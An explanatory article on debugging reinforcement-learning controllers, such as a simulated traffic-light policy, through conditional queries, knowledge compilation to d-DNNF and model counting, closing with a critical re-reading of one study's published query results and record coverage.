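# Debugging a learned controller by conditioning it on states or actions: how the interactive tools work and what the evidence shows

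## What it means to condition a controller

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions, such as how to set traffic lights or move a robot, that a computer arrived at by training rather than one a programmer wrote. Engineers can find an error in ordinary software by reading the code until they reach the wrong line, but a learned controller usually has no such line, so they examine its behaviour instead. They can fix part of the situation, for instance that a car is waiting on the east road, and see which actions follow. They can also fix an action and look at the situations in which the controller takes it. Statisticians call this conditioning, which means restricting attention to the cases in which chosen quantities have chosen values. If the result differs from what the engineers expected, either the controller or their expectation may be wrong.

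### States, actions, rewards and traces

These controllers mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, the controller takes an action in the current state of its surroundings, which then move to a new state and return a number, the reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the usual formal version in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. A state s is a list of values, one for each state variable (they write "feature"), such as the speed of a vehicle. The controller, or policy, is a function π that gives every action a a probability π(a | s) in every complete state s. Training adjusts π to raise the expected sum of future rewards, weighted by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much distant rewards count.

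For example, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated crossing. Each state variable is binary and indicates whether any vehicle is on a given stretch of a given approach. Each action is one of four light phases. The reward is the drop in the vehicles' total waiting time since the previous decision, so it is negative when waiting time has grown. Running the controller and recording each state with the action taken in it produces a trace.

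The designers chose the variables, the actions, the reward and the training procedure, but training produced the rule itself, in the form of a neural network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons each. The version with 80 state variables has roughly 675,000 adjustable numbers. Reading them would not help a programmer understand the rule, because no single number stands for "let the longer queue go first". Each one shifts the scores of the actions in a great many states, by an amount that depends on the others. Listing the network's answers state by state is also impractical, since 80 yes-or-no variables allow 2^80 combinations, about 10^24. Someone watching the simulation sees situations in whatever order the traffic produces them, and may never see the rare combination that matters.

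### Two kinds of query

A state-to-action query fixes the values of some state variables and returns P(action | variables), the probability that the controller takes each action given those values. An action-to-state query fixes the action and returns P(variables | action), the probability of each set of state-variable values given that the controller takes that action.

The two are easy to confuse, and the numbers can be far apart. Suppose the traces from a simple crossing hold 1,000 moments. A car is waiting on the east road in 100 of them, and in 90 of those the controller gives green to east-west traffic. It also gives east-west green in 360 of the remaining 900 moments. Then P(east-west green | car on the east road) is 90 out of 100, or 90%, while P(car on the east road | east-west green) is 90 out of 450, or 20%. Bayes' rule connects them:

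P(variables | action) = P(action | variables) × P(variables) / P(action)

which here gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.45 = 0.2. Someone who asked when the east-west light goes green, and read that the east road was empty four times out of five, might well suspect a broken controller. But a car waits on that road in only 10% of all moments. That 10% is its base rate, the share with nothing fixed, and against it 20% is a doubling. (The lights also have to be green for somebody when the east road is empty.)

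The state-to-action query looks like the safer of the two, because it runs in the same direction as the controller: state in, action out. There is a catch. A controller takes complete states, and a user who fixes one variable out of 80 has not supplied one. Beechey and colleagues point out that π simply does not define what happens when some values are unknown. They consider training a new controller on the known variables alone, and reject it because the new controller would be solving a different problem and need not resemble the old one. They also reject a special "unknown" value in the input, since nothing in training gave that value its meaning. What they settle on is an average:

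P(a | x) = Σ p(s | x) π(a | s), summed over all states s

Here x is the set of values the user fixed, and p(s | x) is how often the running controller is in state s when x holds. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average approximates the real controller's action probabilities with the lowest mean squared error of any rule that uses only the known variables. A user can estimate the average by counting over recorded moments, as in the example above.

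So the answer depends on the traffic as well as on the network. Send more cars down the north road and leave all 675,000 numbers alone, and the percentage for "car on the east road" can still move. It also depends on the controller's own earlier actions, which helped to decide which states came up. This seems to me*less*

 a defect of the query than a plain fact about it, but a user who takes the percentage for a property of the network alone will misread it.

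(A "goal-conditioned" or "return-conditioned" policy is something else: a controller that training has taught to take a goal, or a target for the total reward, as one more input.)

Tools for asking such questions are fairly recent. In 2017 Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah described a system that answers questions about a robot's controller, including when the controller takes a given action. In 2020 Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues gave their traffic-light controller a screen with an on/off switch for each state variable and each action, so users can make both kinds of query on one display. They took the underlying method from a workshop paper by Muise, Shah and others.

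### Selecting, feeding and forcing

When a user flips a switch labelled "car on the east road", the tool could perform any of three operations, and the screen may look much the same for each.

The tool may select the recorded moments in which the variable had that value and count the actions taken, without running the controller. Or it may feed the controller a complete state that the user has made up and display the resulting action. *ORCAID* (2026) includes an interface of roughly this sort, in which the user poses a simulated robot by hand and reads off a formula for its action. The formula comes from a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the controller, so its accuracy depends on how closely the surrogate matches the controller. Or the user may force an action at some moment and let the simulator run on from there. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses large language models to explain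 controllers, handles questions of the form "why not action b instead of action a at time t?" and can also simulate a whole substitute strategy for comparison.

The difference between selecting and the other two is the standard one between observing a variable and setting it. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) illustrates it with a barometer. Observing that the barometer reads x is evidence about an incoming storm, but setting it to read x is not. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after setting x from outside. Setting a variable overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism in place, so its value no longer carries information about its usual causes.

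Selecting and feeding differ in the same way. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-variable example that can be applied to a crossing. Suppose the east road has a sensor and a camera, and both report whether a car is waiting. In the traces they always agree, and each reports a car half the time. The controller gives green to the east road exactly when the sensor reports a car. The camera's signal also enters the network but has no effect.

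When the condition is "camera reports a car", selecting keeps only the recorded moments that meet it. The sensor was on in all of them, so the answer is green in 100% of cases. Feeding sets the camera input to "car" and lets the sensor input vary as it does in the traces. The answer is then green in 50% of cases, the same as when the camera input is set to "no car". An engineer who only used selecting would conclude that the controller relies on the camera and look for the fault in the wrong place.

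Janzing and colleagues argue that setting the input is the right way to find out what a model's output depends on. But it creates states like "camera on, sensor off", which never appear in the traces and for which training may have left the network's output more or less arbitrary. *ReShap* (2026), a method for turning a controller into a more readable surrogate, therefore averages over the distribution of recorded states. Beechey's group mainly does the same but allows either choice. An engineer debugging a controller has little need to choose between the two, and can use selecting to learn what drivers on the east road will experience as long as both devices work, and feeding to learn whether the camera matters by itself. The second result becomes important in practice when the sensor fails and the state missing from the traces occurs.

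Feeding the controller a state is also limited, because it changes only the model's input. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses "intervening on a feature" in this same sense. Typing "car on the east road" doesn't put a car there, so the engineer learns which action the controller would take but nothing about the queue ten seconds later.

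To find out what an action causes, somebody has to force the action and run the simulator, because recorded consequences mislead in the same way as the barometer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so in records of the expert, opening box 1 always goes with finding the prize. If somebody forces the choice of box 1 without that knowledge, the prize turns up half the time, because the choice no longer depends on where the prize is.

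A controller's traces are the same kind of record. If long delays follow most of the moments in which it chose the left-turn phase, the phase may be causing them, or a long left-turn queue may have led to both the choice and the delay. Ortega and colleagues show that selecting and forcing predict the same outcome once the complete state, including the hidden variable, is fixed. But a user who fixes all 80 variables will seldom find a matching recorded case, so users fix two or three, which leaves the other seventy-odd unaccounted for, as the hidden prize was.

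It is harder to determine whether a different action would have changed the outcome of a particular past run. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) separates seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates the last two with a braking car. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is about doing, while "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is about imagining how an actual event would have gone without the hard braking. Forcing an action in a simulator answers the first question. To answer the second, the simulator also has to repeat the chance events of the original run, with the same cars arriving at the same seconds, because otherwise a better outcome may be luck.

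### Debugging as a loop

Debugging with these operations is a loop. The user states an expectation, runs a query, compares the result with the expectation, explains any difference, makes any needed repairs, and queries again.

Suppose a user expects a car alone at the crossing, on the east road, to get a green light. The user sets the variable for a car on the east road to "yes" and all the others to "no", and the answer is green in 60% of cases. This difference between answer and expectation is a mismatch, but not necessarily a fault. The traces may contain only five such moments, so 60% would mean three of them. Their coverage, the share of possible states that they contain, may be so low that the answer is little more than a guess. If a surrogate supplied the answer, the surrogate may be wrong where the controller is right. The user may have overlooked another phase that also lets the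 car through. Or the controller may leave lone cars standing at a red light, which is a fault because its designers would want to change it.

Judging a result depends heavily on what the user expected. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues considered a result satisfactory when it matched their own intuition, which is a natural but weak test. A figure of 60 per cent can easily seem reasonable once it is on the screen, so it helps to write down the expected figure first.

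Repair usually means changing the reward or the training data and retraining the network, which can change its output for any query, including those that previously gave the expected result. The user therefore has to repeat those queries along with the one that failed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that research on human feedback has focused more on how controllers can learn from people than on how people can tell whether their feedback improved the controller.

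## Recording the behaviour and turning it into a model that can be queried

The queries in that loop draw on a record, the traces of every run the engineers kept. The engineers have to decide which runs to make, which variables to record and at what resolution, usually before anyone knows what is wrong with the controller. Any of these decisions can leave a fault out of the record, so that no later query can find it.

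### Which runs to keep

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues finished training their traffic-light controllers and then recorded 100 simulations of each, with an hour and a half of traffic per simulation. During training, a controller takes some actions at random to find better ones. In their set-up, the chance of a random action fell steadily from 99% in the first run to zero in the hundredth. About half the actions recorded midway through training would therefore have been random, and a query could not have distinguished them from actions that followed the learned rule.

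Ordinary runs contain few unusual situations. If no sensor fails during the recorded runs, querying the record cannot show what the controller does when one fails. Engineers can fill such gaps by starting extra runs from situations they set up themselves. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) worked through six typical questions about a trained agent and found that each needed an experiment because observation alone could not answer it.

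Staged runs change the base rates, though. If a third of the record comes from simulated sensor failures, the percentages shown when no variable is fixed no longer describe a normal day. Adding a variable that marks the staged runs lets the user leave them out.

### Which variables to name

The traffic-light controller's 80 variables leave out vehicle speed and the phase that is currently green, although other designers of such controllers have included one or the other. Suppose the lights keep switching away from the east-west road after ten seconds, the length of a single phase, while half the queue is still waiting. To find this fault, a user has to condition on two facts together, that east-west was green until now and that cars are still waiting there. The record includes the waiting cars, but it includes the previous phase only if someone added it. Without that variable, the user can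 still ask how often the east-west road gets green when cars are waiting, but the answer may look normal.

Users cannot ask about a fault that depends on a variable missing from the record. Sometimes they can detect the omission because the same recorded state appears with different actions. A network that always picks its highest-scoring action shouldn't produce such pairs if the record includes all its inputs. They can appear if the record omits an input or if the controller keeps a memory of earlier steps. Lymperopoulos and Scheutz make the general point in *Oh, Now I See What You Want* that agents typically act partly on internal states an observer cannot see, so models built on the observable state alone predict them poorly.

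Counting these clashes is a quick check. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) describes an equivalent check for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Its toy example uses three decision trees that vote on a fruit from its sweetness, greenness and roundness. Of the eight possible inputs, one is labelled both grape and banana, and another gets no label. In a record of a controller, a state with two actions may mean that a variable is missing, while a state with no action never came up. Finding no clashes is weaker evidence that the record includes every relevant variable, because a missing one may have kept the same value in every recorded run.

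### Cutting continuous values into true or false

The compilation method described below works on true-or-false variables, so every distance, speed and queue length has to become one or more predicates. A predicate is a true-or-false test on the state, named so that a person can understand it, such as "gap to the car ahead under 10 metres".

Wollenstein-Betech's group divided each 750-metre approach into cells and recorded each cell only as empty or occupied, so one car in a cell looks the same as four. The group notes that longer cells lose detail, while shorter ones require more computation and longer training. A car speeding through a cell also gives the same value as a car stuck in a queue there. The group suspects this is why controllers that received the nearest two or three cells of each lane group performed worse than one that received only the nearest.

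Those cuts were part of the controller's own input. When the controller receives exact numbers and only the record has cuts, the cuts can mislead the user. For example, suppose a vehicle controller brakes whenever the gap falls below 8 metres. A query for "gap under 10 metres" might show it braking in perhaps 80% of cases, which looks erratic even though the controller is consistent and the cut is in the wrong place. A cut can also hide a real failure, which is worse. If the controller fails to brake at gaps between 2 and 2.5 metres, that failure may make up only a percent or two of the cases covered by the same query. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues call the choice of thresholds a very complex task and leave the handling of continuous values to future work.

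Quantities with more than two levels need several variables. Audemard and colleagues give the standard encoding, which uses one variable per value and constraints that make exactly one of them true. For the four light phases, this takes six clauses of the form "not both of these two" and one clause requiring at least one phase. Without these constraints, a formula may allow moments with two phases at once, and a program would count them along with the real ones. Niveau, Fargier and colleagues, in *Knowledge Compilation Using Interval Automata and Applications to Planning*, propose a compiled structure that handles discrete and continuous variables together, with decision policies for autonomous systems as a main use. This structure may reduce the need to divide continuous quantities into levels.

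### From a record to a formula

Knowledge compilation rewrites a logical formula into a form that a program can use to answer many questions quickly. The rewriting may be slow, but it is done only once. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares the target forms by how compact they are and by which operations they allow in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The time needed to solve hard logical problems can instead double with every added variable.

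The workshop paper behind the traffic-light tool is *Modeling Blackbox Agent Behaviour via Knowledge Compilation*, by Muise, Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues (2020). A crossing with two state variables is enough to follow its method. Let x mean "car east", y "car north" and a "green for east-west", and suppose the record holds three cases:

| Situation | x | y | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the east road only | true | false | true |
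| Car on the north road only | false | true | false |
| Cars on both roads | true | true | false |

Each state-action pair becomes a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and". The record as a whole is the disjunction of these conjunctions, meaning that they are joined by "or":

(x and not y and a) or (not x and y and not a) or (x and y and not a)

This is disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A model of the formula assigns true or false to every variable in a way that makes the formula true, so here each case in the record is one model.

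The next step rewrites the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses in which each clause is an "or". The main reason is practical, since the available compilers take CNF as input. For the example, the result is

(x or y) and (a or y) and (not a or not y)

which reads quite naturally as three statements. There is a car somewhere. If the north road is empty, east-west gets green. If the north road has a car, it doesn't.

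Multiplying out the brackets to reach this form is practical only for tiny records. In the example, choosing one literal (a variable or its negation) from each of the three conjunctions gives 27 clauses, nearly all redundant, and each further case triples that number. The usual solution is to give each case a label variable and write "at least one label is true", along with "if this label is true, then x", "if this label is true, then not y" and so on. A record with m different cases and n variables per case then needs m × n + 1 clauses, which is 10 for the example. Two different complete cases cannot both hold, so each model has exactly one true label and the number of models stays at three.

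### Compiling it

The target is deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. A formula in negation normal form uses only "and", "or" and "not", and applies "not" only to single variables.

Muise, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Fast d-DNNF Compilation with sharpSAT* how their compiler, DSHARP, produces a d-DNNF from a CNF formula. The program searches through all the formula's solutions and records the search as it goes. It picks a variable, sets it to true, works out which other values this forces, solves what remains, and then does the same with the variable set to false.

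Take the three clauses above and start with a. If a is true, the last clause forces y to be false, and the clause "x or y" then forces x to be true. If a is false, "a or y" forces y to be true, and all the clauses hold whatever x is. The written search is therefore

(a and x and not y) or (not a and y)

DSHARP also saves work on larger formulas. When the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, it solves each group separately and joins the results with "and". When it meets a group it has already solved, it links to the earlier result instead of solving it again. The output is therefore a graph with shared parts, which can be much smaller than the list of cases.

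### Conditioning and counting

A program counts the models of the compiled form by replacing every literal with 1, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". This gives the right count because the compiled form has three properties that formulas in general don't have.

Decomposability requires that the parts joined by an "and" share no variables. Any model of one part is then compatible with any model of another, so multiplying the parts' model counts gives the count for the whole formula. In "x and not x", both parts use x. Each part has one model, so multiplying gives 1, but the formula has no models.

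Determinism requires that any two parts joined by an "or" contradict each other. No assignment can then satisfy both parts, so adding their counts never counts an assignment twice. In the compiled example, one part contains a and the other contains not a. The formula "x or y" is not deterministic. Two of the four possible assignments make x true and two make y true, which adds up to four, but only three satisfy the formula because one makes both x and y true.

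Smoothness requires that the parts joined by an "or" mention the same variables. The search result above is not smooth, as x is missing from its right-hand part, and the count comes out as 1 + 1 = 2. That part really stands for two models, one with a car on the east road and one without. Adding "x or not x", which is always true, restores the missing factor:

(a and x and not y) or (not a and y and (x or not x))

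The count is now 1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (1 + 1) = 3, as it should be.

Conditioning on x means replacing x with true and "not x" with false, or with 1 and 0 in the arithmetic. This gives 1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (1 + 0) = 2 models in which a car is on the east road. Fixing a as well, by setting "not a" to 0, leaves 1 model, so P(a | x) = 1/2. The opposite query uses the same form. Fixing a first leaves one model, and x is true in it, so P(x | a) = 1.

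Each count takes one pass through the graph, in time proportional to the graph's size. *On the tractable counting of theory models* presents a linear-time method for counting the models as literals are asserted, retracted or flipped, which happens when a user clicks the switches on a display.

The form can also be used to explain decisions. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, prove that a program can find, in polynomial time, a minimal set of variable values that guarantees a decision. The program starts with all the values fixed, frees them one at a time, and keeps a value free if the decision still cannot change. In the crossing, when there is a car on the east road only, freeing x doesn't change the decision, because every recorded case with an empty north road has green for east-west. Freeing y as well can change it, so "no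 car north" is the minimal explanation. However, this explanation rests on a single case, the only one in the record with an empty north road. Huang and colleagues don't face this problem because their classifiers give an answer for every input.

### Distinct cases and frequencies

Suppose the east-only case occurred 90 times in the traces and the both-roads case 10 times. Someone who asks how often east-west gets green when a car is on the east road would expect 90%. The compiled form still gives 50%, because repeating a case in a disjunction is logically equivalent to writing it once, so the repetitions are lost before compilation starts.

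The published formula for the traffic-light tool is of this kind: the number of models with a variable fixed, divided by the number of all models. Its percentages should therefore be shares of distinct recorded cases, not shares of time. (One of the published answers, exactly 50% for each of two phases, is what a pair of distinct cases would give.)

Shares of distinct cases can help someone look for rare faults, because a situation seen once counts as much as one seen ten thousand times. But the share depends on which variables the engineers chose. For example, they might add a variable z, "car south", to the crossing. If z is always false in the east-only case but takes both values when cars are on the east and north roads, there are three east-road cases, and only one of them has east-west green. The answer to the same query drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the controller's behaviour hasn't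 changed and the frequency is still 90%.

Weighted model counting restores the frequencies. Each literal gets a weight, the weight of a model is the product of its literals' weights, and the program adds up these model weights instead of counting each model as 1. On a smooth d-DNNF, this takes the same single pass, with the weights in place of the 1s. In the original example, "a" gets weight 90, "not a" gets weight 10 and every other literal gets weight 1. With x fixed, the total weight is 90 × 1 × 1 + 10 × 1 × (1 + 0) = 100, and models containing "a" account for 90 of it, or 90%.

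That was easy because, once x is fixed, the action alone tells the two cases apart. A real record usually has far more cases than variables, so one weight per literal will not generally reproduce every frequency. The label variables from the CNF step can reproduce them if each label gets a weight equal to the number of times its case occurred. The compiled form then needs a separate leaf for each case that occurred more than once, which uses up some of the space that compilation was meant to save.

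Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues mention weighted counting only as future work, and for a different purpose. Their method assumes that the controller always takes the same action in the same state, and they want weights to handle controllers that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. If each recorded state is weighted by its number of visits multiplied by the controller's probability of taking the action there, the weighted count estimates the average that Beechey and colleagues recommend for incomplete states.

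Plain counting is very inaccurate for a controller with some randomness. If the controller gives east-west traffic a green light in 995 of 1,000 visits to a state and a red light in the other five, the disjunction contains both cases and each counts as one, so plain counting treats them as equally likely.

### States that never came up

In the example, no trace contains a moment with both roads empty. If a user fixes x and y to false, the model count is zero, so the share of models with green is zero divided by zero. A tool should report this as "no recorded case", because displaying 0% would look like a finding about the controller. The missing case is harder to notice when the user fixes only x to false. The form then gives a 0% chance of green for east-west, based on the north-only case alone.

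Each case can instead be encoded as a rule, such as "if the east road has a car and the north road is empty, then east-west is green", with all the rules joined by "and". No rule covers the state with both roads empty, so the formula allows it with either action. The formula now has five models, and P(a | not x) rises from 0 to 1/3, though neither value is based on observing the controller at an empty crossing.

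With 80 variables, this choice would largely determine the answers. Any record would miss nearly all of the 2^80 states, and the rule encoding allows all four phases in each missing state, which would pull most answers towards 25% per phase. Most of the published traffic-light percentages are far from 25%, so they probably come from an encoding closer to the plain disjunction. The 2020 workshop paper offers several encodings with different properties, and the traffic-light study does not state which one it used or how it handled unseen states.

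### Cost, current software and the plain table

Compilation can be slow or fail. Muise and colleagues tested the DSHARP compiler on 300 benchmark problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 1.5 gigabytes of memory for each. It compiled 286 of them. The established compiler, c2d, compiled 275 and took about 27 times as long on average. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025), which applies the same method to planning problems, still describes compilation as the computationally demanding step. Many queries can share one compilation, but only until the next repair, because a retrained controller needs a new record and a new compilation.

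Software for querying compiled forms has kept improving. *decdnnf_rs* (Lagniez and Lonca, 2026) presents a library that checks whether a d-DNNF has any models, counts them, lists them without repeats, retrieves the model at a given position in the list directly, and draws models at random with equal probability. A debugger could use the random draws to look at a few of the concrete situations that a percentage summarises. The library conditions by changing weights, as in the arithmetic above, so it never rebuilds the graph. It also keeps track of smoothness without storing all the "x or not x" padding. ProvSQL's *knowledge compilation* page documents how a database can connect to d4, c2d, DSHARP and several other compilers to compute probabilities.

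A plain table of the recorded states and actions may be enough. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues argue that a table of states and actions would quickly become too large, which is true if it lists all possible states. But a table of recorded states has at most one row per decision, so 100 runs of 5,400 seconds, with at least ten seconds between decisions, give no more than 54,000 rows. An ordinary computer can filter and count those in a fraction of a second. The table also keeps repeated entries, so frequencies can be counted directly.

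The record is a disjunction of complete, distinct cases, so it already has all three properties needed for fast counting. No variable occurs twice in a case, any two cases contradict each other, and all cases mention the same variables. Compiling the record can help only by making it smaller.

The traffic-light tool shows its users the graph, and a smaller form might be easier to read, but there is little evidence for that benefit. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood logical explanations in highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks. The size of the formula and the presence of negated connectives significantly affected comprehension, but the formal properties that researchers usually associate with readability predicted it poorly.

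Compilation makes much more sense when the formula describes states that nobody has recorded, because a table would need a row for each state, while a compiled form may stay small. Armstrong and Muise (2023), in *The Generalizability of FOND Solutions in Uncertain Environments*, wrote a formula for all the states that a planning program's policy can handle and used a model counter to count them. Audemard and colleagues start from a logical circuit that gives the same output as the classifier for every input. The same approach would let queries about a controller cover unseen states, but somebody would first have to turn the controller itself into a formula. For a network with 675,000 parameters, that formula may well be too large to compile.

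## A traffic-light controller examined by conditioning

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues compiled the records of their traffic-light controllers and published the answers to four queries. This section goes through each answer, since the paper's definitions sometimes support a more exact reading than the published one.

### The crossing and its controllers

The crossing is modelled in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Four 750-metre roads lead into it, each with four incoming lanes. The leftmost lane is for left turns and has its own light. The other three share a light and carry all other traffic. The paper calls each of these two streams a movement, so the four roads have eight movements in total.

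Each movement has ten cells, and a cell's variable is true when at least one vehicle is in it. The paper's diagram gives cell lengths of 7, 12, 20, 40, 60, 240 and 350 metres, and ten cells fill the 750-metre road exactly if the first four are 7 metres each. The last two then cover 590 metres, so a controller gets fine detail near the stop line and very little about the far end of the road.

At each decision, the controller picks one of four phases: north-south straight on (NS), north-south left turn (NSL), east-west straight on (EW) or east-west left turn (EWL). A phase lasts ten seconds, and the controller can pick the same one any number of times in a row. If it picks a different phase, four seconds of yellow come first.

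The reward is the drop in total waiting time since the last decision, and a car counts as waiting whenever its speed is below a set threshold. The printed formula adds up the waiting time of every car that has arrived so far. That total can never fall, so no reward could be positive. In *Deep Q-Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, Vidali documents code for a nearly identical crossing, and that code removes a car's waiting time from the total once the car has crossed. The study took its simulation environment from earlier work by Vidali and others, so it probably removed those times too. Under that rule, if five cars each wait ten seconds longer while a car that had waited 60 seconds gets through, the reward is 60 − 50 = 10.

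The controllers learned by deep Q-learning. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the program moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the four phases a′ available there, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. There are too many states to store estimates for each one, so a neural network computes the four estimates from the state. After training, the controller selects the phase with the highest estimate. It has no memory and no clock, so the same state always produces the same phase.

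The group trained seven controllers and named each after the number of cells it receives per movement, counted from the stop line: Agents 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Given the cell lengths above, Agent 1 receives data on the first 7 metres of each movement and Agent 7 on the first 100. Traffic varied from run to run, rising and falling at random on each road.

### The four published answers

The interface has a column of switches for the state variables and actions, next to a drawing of the compiled formula under the current condition. Any variable the user doesn't set stays unassigned. The compiled form suits this kind of interaction because conditioning a formula in that form gives another formula in the same form, as *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) explains.

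Three of the four queries run from state to action:

| Agent | Condition | NS | NSL | EW | EWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car in the first east straight-on cell, first east left-turn cell open, no car in any other cell | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | None | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| 7 | Car in the first east straight-on cell, everything else open | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

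The last row adds up to 99.3%, and the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. Rounding four figures to one decimal place can account for at most 0.2 points of it, but a misprint in one entry (8.0 for 8.7, say) would account for all of it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison, in which the share of EW rises from 37.3% to 58.2%.

The fourth query does the reverse, fixing the phase NS for Agent 1 and finding how likely each cell is to contain a vehicle.

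### Two states behind a 50% answer

The group reads the first row to mean that Agent 1 will choose EW or EWL "with 50% chance". Under the paper's definitions, however, the controller is deterministic, so it always chooses the same phase in a given state. The query fixes seven of Agent 1's eight variables and leaves only the east left-turn cell open, so it covers exactly two states, one with a car in that cell and one without. The answer can be 50–50 only if both states appeared in the record and Agent 1 chose EW in one and EWL in the other.

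The user can't tell from the percentage which phase goes with which state. Agent 1 may choose EW when a lone car is waiting to go straight, and EWL when another car is also waiting to turn left. That would be sensible, since the left-turning car would clear first and the state would then change to the one that gets EW. But the same row would appear if Agent 1 chose EWL for the lone car going straight. The left-turn light would then turn green for an empty lane while the car stayed where it was. Because the state would not have changed, Agent 1 would make the same choice every ten seconds until another vehicle arrived and changed it.

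The second possibility is a plain fault, and the published answer fits both possibilities equally well. One more click, setting the east left-turn cell to "no car", would have shown which is correct. The compiled formula can also list the individual cases that meet a condition, and here there are only two. Nobody needs a record for Agent 1, because it has only 2^8 = 256 possible states. A short program could feed every state to the network and print the whole controller as a table.

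### Shares of states and shares of green time

With nothing fixed, Agent 7's straight-on phases make up 70.9% of the total and its left-turn phases 29.1%. The paper describes this as an uneven split of "time" and attributes it to the heavier traffic going straight on. But the paper's formula counts each distinct state once, so the 37.3% for EW is the share of recorded states in which Agent 7 chose EW, not necessarily the share of time.

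The difference between the left-turn phases' share of the states and their share of the time depends on how often states repeat. With 56 variables, most of Agent 7's recorded states in heavy traffic may well be unique, in which case the two shares would be nearly equal. If Agent 7 chooses the left-turn phases mostly in response to a few recurring patterns, their share of the states would be smaller than their share of the time. Counting every decision would have avoided the problem, because each one gives ten seconds of green.

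The only expectation was that the controller would prefer the straight-on phases to the left-turn phases, which many bad controllers would also do. A rough figure could have been calculated in advance. By default, Vidali's code sends 75% of cars straight on and lets the other 25% turn left or right. If half of those turn left, one lane carries 12.5% of the traffic and the other three carry about 29% each. Dividing green time in proportion to the cars per lane would give the straight-on phases about 70%. The reported 70.9% is closer to this than the rough estimate justifies, since the study varied its traffic flows and the figure counts states. Still, an expectation of 70% would have been a stronger test, because it could much more easily have proved wrong.

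### A car at the east stop line

The authors wanted the third row to show the "marginal gain" for EW when a car is in the first east cell. The row gives the share with a car there, and the row above it gives the share over all states, which already include those with a car. The gain from the car is the difference between the states with it and the states without it, and that depends on the base rate p, the share of recorded states in which the cell is occupied:

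P(EW | no car) = (37.3% − 58.2% × p) / (1 − p)

If p is 20%, this comes to about 32%, and the car is associated with a rise of 26 points. If p is 50%, it comes to about 16%, and the rise is 42 points. The paper does not report p.

Even the right difference would not show that the controller responds to the car, because a timer that ignores traffic could produce the same difference. A timer that runs through NS, NSL, EW and EWL in turn gives each phase 25% of all decisions. Cars collect on the east road while its light is red, so a car might be at the east stop line in 40% of the moments just before NS, 60% before NSL, 80% before EW and 20% before EWL, when the road has just had its green. Among the decisions with a car at the line, EW's share would then rise from 25% to 80 out of 200, or 40%.

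Agent 7 receives no clock, so it cannot be a timer. But it could have learned to respond only to the north and south roads, switching to EW when they are empty. Cars would have gathered on the east road by then, so the third row would again show a rise. Or it might respond to the queue further back, which usually comes with a car in the first cell. Distinguishing these explanations takes an experiment, as in the cases that Déletang and colleagues studied. A direct test would take recorded states with a car in the first east cell, set that one variable to "no car", run the network on both versions and count how often the phase changes.

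The action-to-state query on NS also lacks a baseline. The paper reports that when Agent 1 chooses NS, vehicles are very likely on the north and south straight-on movements and less likely elsewhere, as its authors expected. It doesn't report how likely a vehicle is in each cell when the phase is not fixed. If the record contains all 256 states, each cell is occupied in exactly half of them, so the baseline is 50% no matter how few cars turn left in the simulation. If the record contains fewer states, the baselines would differ from cell to cell.

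All the answers matched the authors' intuition, and they found no fault. They conclude that the technique "naturally lends itself to debugging black-box controllers". The study shows that the queries run on a trained network's record and return readable answers. But only the authors used the tool, and they did not plant a fault to see whether a query would expose it. The first row is also compatible with a controller that leaves a lone car stuck at a red light.

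### How much the records could cover

The paper's definitions also limit how many of the possible states the recorded runs can cover. Each agent's 100 recorded runs contain at most 54,000 decisions. If the phase changed at every decision, the yellow lights would reduce this to about 38,600. An agent that receives k cells of each movement has 8k variables and 2^(8k) possible states. The last column below assumes that no state repeated, which gives the highest possible coverage.

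| Agent | Distance covered | Possible states | Largest share a record could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m | 256 | all |
| 2 | 14 m | 65,536 | 82% |
| 3 | 21 m | about 17 million | 0.3% |
| 5 | 40 m | about 10^12 | 1 in 20 million |
| 7 | 100 m | about 7 × 10^16 | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| 9 | 400 m | about 5 × 10^21 | 1 in 9 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 750 m | about 10^24 | 1 in 2 × 10^19 |

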